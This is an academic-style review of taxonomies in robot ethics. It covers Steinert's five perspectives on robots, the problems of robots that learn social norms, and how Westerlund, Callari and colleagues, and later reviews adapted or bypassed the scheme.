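A robot that felt nothing would still have to behave acceptably around people, and many roboticists hope to achieve this by teaching robots social norms. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz argues in Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024) that the value alignment problem, making machines behave consistently with human values, should be called "norm alignment". Steinert's own account of moral agents includes sensitivity to norms, but the 2023 paper he co-authored on norm-compliant robots shows that focusing on norms leaves out a lot.

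The paper treats norms as behaviour that people in a group observe because others expect it of them, such as not laughing at funerals. People may follow a norm they think is bad. The paper describes seven problems for robots that follow norms: bias, paternalism, the tyranny of the majority, pluralistic ignorance, paths of least resistance, outdated norms, and changes in norms that the robots themselves cause. The receptionist robot showed bias when it asked a visitor to remove her veil.

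Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group privately dislike a norm but each believes the others support it. The paper cites research on American campuses in which students drank heavily partly because they wrongly thought their dislike of heavy drinking was unusual. A robot that learned norms by watching or asking those students would learn that heavy drinking was expected. If it then acted on that norm, it would give each student more false evidence that the others approved.

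Outdated norms are a problem even for a robot that keeps learning. In early 2020, people in Europe stopped shaking hands within weeks, and a robot that kept offering its hand would have been a nuisance or worse. The first people to abandon a norm look just like people who are breaking it, so a robot that updates quickly may copy somebody's bad manners, while one that updates slowly will help preserve a norm that its users are trying to drop.

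Robots can also change the norms they are supposed to follow. Suppose a robot has a nurse's bedside manner but cannot give medicine or handle an emergency. Patients have to remember what not to ask it, and nurses have to learn not to leave it alone with patients for too long. Over time, people may accept a machine that cannot care about anyone as an adequate carer, even though the robot has followed every norm of good nursing its designers gave it.

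These cases complicate the idea that a robot acts well if it is sensitive to norms. In a starker example from the paper's discussion of majorities, white Americans generally endorsed racial segregation for much of the country's history. A robot that had perfectly learned the norms of a segregated town would have helped to enforce them. To act well, it would have needed to recognise that the norms were unjust, which is much harder than detecting what people expect.

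Steinert and his co-author suggest that developers keep a robot's norms up to date, include marginalised groups in the design, and use focus groups to find out whether people themselves endorse a norm or only think that others do. These measures are sensible, but they leave it to people to decide which norms are good. They may make a robot behave better, but its developers remain largely responsible for what it does because it depends on them for that judgement.

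## How later authors used and changed the taxonomy

Westerlund's January 2020 article in the *Technology Innovation Management Review* updates Steinert's taxonomy for "smart robots". Westerlund uses this term for autonomous AI systems that work with people and learn from their surroundings, experience and human feedback. The article keeps the four clusters under slightly different names, leaves out the meta-perspective and adds two dimensions that connect the clusters.

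### Two dimensions behind the four clusters

Each cluster becomes one end of a dimension. One dimension is agency, which ranges from the robot as an amoral tool ("mere means") to the robot as a "moral agent". The other is the object of moral judgment, or whether the consequences of right and wrong actions fall on the robot ("recipient of ethical behaviour") or on society ("ethical impact-factor").

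Any discussion of a robot then has a place on both dimensions, so it falls under at least two perspectives. For example, someone who asks whether an owner may mistreat a robot pet is discussing the robot both as a tool and as the object of judgment. The dimensions give one reason why the boundaries between the perspectives are blurry, as Steinert had said they were.

Steinert also recommended using key concepts from ethics as dimensions, and Westerlund follows that advice. Westerlund's contribution was to combine the agency of machines, which James Moor had discussed in 2006, with the object of moral judgment, which Davenport had discussed in 2014.

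The article is inconsistent about what the agency dimension measures. In the abstract, it is the ethical agency of smart robots, but in the main text it is also the ethical agency of the humans who use them. A surgeon is a full moral agent whether the surgical robot is simple or sophisticated, so measuring the surgeon's agency would not distinguish one robot from another. The dimension makes more sense as a measure of the robot's own capacity to do right or wrong.

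Westerlund says that a robot can be a tool, an agent or both, whatever the object of moral judgment is. Examples of all four combinations are easy to find:

- Tool, with the robot as object: a family throws out a homecare robot that has no real autonomy.
- Tool, with society as object: simple warehouse robots put much of a town out of work.
- Agent, with society as object: trading robots choose their own strategies and crash a market.
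- Agent, with the robot as object: a robot learns to reason its way out of wanting to do its job, and its owner forces it to carry on. Westerlund takes this case from Petersen's 2007 article on robot servitude.

So the dimensions are logically independent, but they may go together in practice, because a robot that can reason about whether it wants its job can much more plausibly be wronged than a vacuum cleaner can.

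The dimension for the object of moral judgment has a bigger problem. Its two ends, the robot and society, are not opposites, and Westerlund accepts that one action can affect both. It would be clearer to ask two yes-or-no questions: whether the action affects the robot, and whether it affects society. The dimension also leaves out individual people. If a surgical robot injures a patient, the victim is neither the robot nor society as a whole. Westerlund could count the patient as part of society, but then that end of the dimension would cover every harm to any human, and Steinert's separate interest in how robots change norms and values would be lost.

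### Whether older ways of sorting robots are obsolete

Westerlund claims that sorting robots by autonomy is becoming obsolete because smarter robots are all becoming autonomous or semi-autonomous. Sorting them by area of use is also getting harder, because one robot can now have many uses. The article's example is Samsung's Ballie, a small rolling home robot. It is meant to be a companion, personal assistant, pet, fitness assistant and carer, and to coordinate the other robots in the house.

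Ballie is a good counterexample to any scheme that gives each robot a single area, but someone could list several areas for it. The areas would still matter, because the robot's camera raises different worries when Ballie is helping its owner to bed than when it is helping with exercise in the living room.

The claim about autonomy is less convincing. "Semi-autonomous" covers both a drone whose operator approves every shot and a car that asks its driver to take over in fog, and the two leave people with very different responsibilities. Westerlund relies on such differences elsewhere, calling the degree of autonomy a crucial indicator of how smart a robot is. Westerlund also reports the view that only strong autonomy, the ability to determine one's own will and course of action, would justify holding a robot liable. It would be hard to place a robot between "tool" and "moral agent" without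 asking how autonomous it is.

### What the framework loses without the meta-perspective

The meta-perspective does not fit on either dimension because it is about researchers, which may be why Westerlund left it out. But Westerlund's own advice to engineers shows why it is useful. Westerlund recommends that robots learn by imitating people rather than follow ethical rules imposed by engineers, and warns that such robots may misjudge some groups because of unbalanced historical data. Better data would help, but the team also has to ask, under Steinert's fifth heading, who chose the people for the robot to imitate and why their behaviour seemed normal to the researchers.

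It would also prompt readers to examine the article's assumptions. Westerlund describes smart robots as a new robotic "species", a metaphor that might make them seem more like beings with interests of their own, though the article sets aside the idea of treating robots as persons. The article also cites a forecast that the market for smart robots would grow from $4.5 billion in 2017 to $15 billion by 2023, which might make their spread seem inevitable.

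Westerlund comes close to the meta-perspective in suggesting that future researchers find out whether negative public opinion about robots depends on the perspective people take. But such a study would examine the public, whereas Steinert wanted ethicists and roboticists to examine themselves.

### A merged list in a review of human-robot collaboration

Westerlund changed the taxonomy deliberately, but Callari and colleagues seem to have changed it by accident. They write about the ethics of human-robot collaboration, in which people and robots share tasks in the same space, such as a factory floor. They merged Steinert's taxonomy with Veruggio and Operto's four positions and credited the result to both sources.

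They searched Web of Science, Scopus, Medline, Google Scholar and several other databases, combining "ethics", "roboethics" and "moral agency" with terms for collaborative, social, assistive and military robots. They screened the results by abstract, loaded the selected papers into NVivo, a text-analysis program, and coded the material together. They did not report how many papers they selected, so readers cannot tell how many each class contains.

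Their coding frame mirrored the four classes, which they had fixed before they began. This is a reasonable way to organise a large literature, but it is a poor way to discover that a class is missing, because the coders have to put each passage under whichever heading fits best. The results therefore depend heavily on the headings:

| Steinert's abstract | Westerlund | Callari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
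| Mere means to achieve a specific goal | Amoral and passive tools | Mere (intelligent) machines |
| Addressee or recipient of ethical behaviour | Recipients of ethical behaviour in society | Robots have ethical dimensions (a partial match) |
| Moral agent | Moral and active agents | Robots possess moral agency |
| Ethical impact-factor | Ethical impact-makers in society | No equivalent |
| Meta-perspective | No equivalent | No equivalent |
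| No equivalent | No equivalent | Robots are a new species |

Callari and colleagues' label "mere machines" is similar to Steinert's "mere means", but they put much more under it. Their section on machines covers factories and armies. It includes questions about the use of particular robots, such as who is accountable when a military robot picks the wrong target and what managers may do with data on workers' performance. It also includes fears that robots could create a jobless society and make wars more likely by reducing an army's own casualties. In Steinert's taxonomy, the last two concerns would come under the ethical impact-factor.

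"Recipient of ethical behaviour" only partly matches "ethical dimensions". The heading comes from Veruggio and Operto, but the section under it cites Steinert several times on robots designed to seem to have feelings. Nearly all the concerns in the section are about patients, such as their privacy and whether a robot might deceive them, whereas Steinert's cluster is about whether people owe anything to the robot.

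"Moral agent" means much the same in both lists. The fourth class, robots as a new species, comes from Veruggio and Operto's list, not Steinert's. Callari and colleagues credit it to Steinert in their introduction but do not cite him in their section on it. That section covers superintelligent AI, robots powered by living muscle, and cyborg-type machines.

The substitution leaves their map without a heading for robots' effects on society, although they say in their introduction that human-robot collaboration raises concerns for individuals, organisations and society. Job losses therefore appear as a problem with industrial machines, and the likelihood of war as a problem with military ones. A reader could easily miss that both can result from many separate decisions to use robots that work as intended.

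Callari and colleagues also move the question of robot rights to the end of the section on new species, where they ask whether it is acceptable to kick a robot and whether robots should have rights. People can already kick robots today, but placing the question next to superintelligence makes it seem to belong to the distant future. Steinert's second cluster lets readers discuss whether kicking a robot is wrong without assuming that robots will surpass humans.

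### How widely others have used it

Few authors seem to have used the taxonomy. Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024), from an index of academic citations, shows 17 citations for *The Five Robots* as of 1 February 2024, an average of fewer than two a year over almost a decade. It ranks seventh by citations among the 15 Steinert papers listed, although none of the others with a date is older. His three papers on brain-computer interfaces account for 132 of his 280 citations, and a 2021 paper on the coronavirus and value change has 54.

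The citation count is a rough guide. An index that included more books and theses would probably list more citations. The count also weights every citation equally, whether an author builds a framework on the paper, as Westerlund did, or mentions it once.

Harris and Anthis's 2021 review of writing on the moral consideration of artificial entities included 294 items. Its appendix, on the Sentience Institute's website, summarises them and has no entry for Steinert. His absence is surprising at first, since one of his four clusters is about the same subject, and it might look like further evidence of neglect.

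Harris and Anthis's search method makes it less surprising. In August and September 2020 they ran ten searches for phrases such as "robot rights", "moral consideration" and "moral patient". Steinert's abstract calls the robot an "addressee/recipient of ethical behavior" and contains none of these phrases. They also searched Google Scholar, where they looked at no more than the first 200 results of any search. Their search for "moral consideration" or "moral concern" together with robots, machines or AI returned 8,690 results, so they could easily have missed a relevant paper.

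Alternatively, they may have found the paper and rejected it, because they excluded works that mentioned the topic only very briefly. But they did include a few general surveys with short discussions of it, such as a chapter by Tzafestas on issues in roboethics. We can't tell from the missing entry which explanation is right, whether they thought Steinert's second cluster was unimportant, or whether roboticists were ignoring the taxonomy. But it does suggest that in 2020 someone searching for work on robots' moral standing with the usual keywords would probably not have found *The Five Robots*.

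Many other papers had the same problem. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, found that people who wrote about AI rights often seemed unaware of others with overlapping interests. Petersen, for example, called the ethics of robot servitude "strangely neglected" but missed most of the earlier writing on legal rights for artificial entities. Harris's chronology lists machine ethics and roboethics together as one of about a dozen contributing streams, alongside animal ethics, law and science fiction. Someone who came to robot rights from law or animal ethics might never have looked at a paper on roboethics.

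### Other answers to the same need

Engineers can also get help with the ethics of a robot from schemes that don't draw on Steinert's clusters. In *Categorizing Social Robots*, which came out in the same year as Westerlund's article, Störzinger, Misselhorn and colleagues sort social robots by four dimensions that matter for ethical, legal and social questions. They think many evaluations of social robots are too broad and abstract. They argue that each combination of positions on the dimensions brings its own typical challenges, rather than asking whether such robots are good or bad in general. They want designers to consider those challenges and find creative solutions.

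A nursing home might have two robots, a furry seal that residents stroke and a screen on wheels through which their families can talk to them. Under Steinert's scheme, the designers of both would answer the same five sets of questions. A scheme that sorts the robots themselves could list deception as a concern for the seal and privacy as a concern for the screen, which is more useful to a designer who already has a particular machine in mind. Westerlund concedes that the article discusses robots in general at an abstract level, although the ethical questions vary greatly between assistive, social and military robots.

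Being so specific narrows the scope. Dimensions for social robots are not much help with an autonomous weapon or a trading robot, both of which Steinert's headings cover. A designer who looks up the typical challenges for one kind of robot may also miss the effects of millions of people buying one, which depend on more than the design.

In *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 248 publications on social robots in the care of older people. They sorted the ethical points by whom they affect: those receiving care, those providing it, and society and the healthcare system. Within each group, they separated opportunities from hazards. The article's reference list includes neither Steinert's paper nor *Categorizing Social Robots*, but a separate supplement lists the reviewed works.

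Their method was nearly the reverse of Callari and colleagues'. Two researchers each read the same ten publications and developed categories from what they found, and the team then revised the categories using further samples. The finished scheme has 60 categories at its first level alone. It is better suited to finding unexpected topics but much harder to remember than Steinert's five headings.

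Leineweber and colleagues started from the literature but still made some choices in advance. They looked for points that bear on five principles, including autonomy and justice, and all three of their groups consist of people. Their scheme has a clear place for robots' effects on society, unlike the review by Callari and colleagues. But it has no group for the robot itself, so it has no obvious place for an argument that throwing away an unwanted care robot could wrong the robot.
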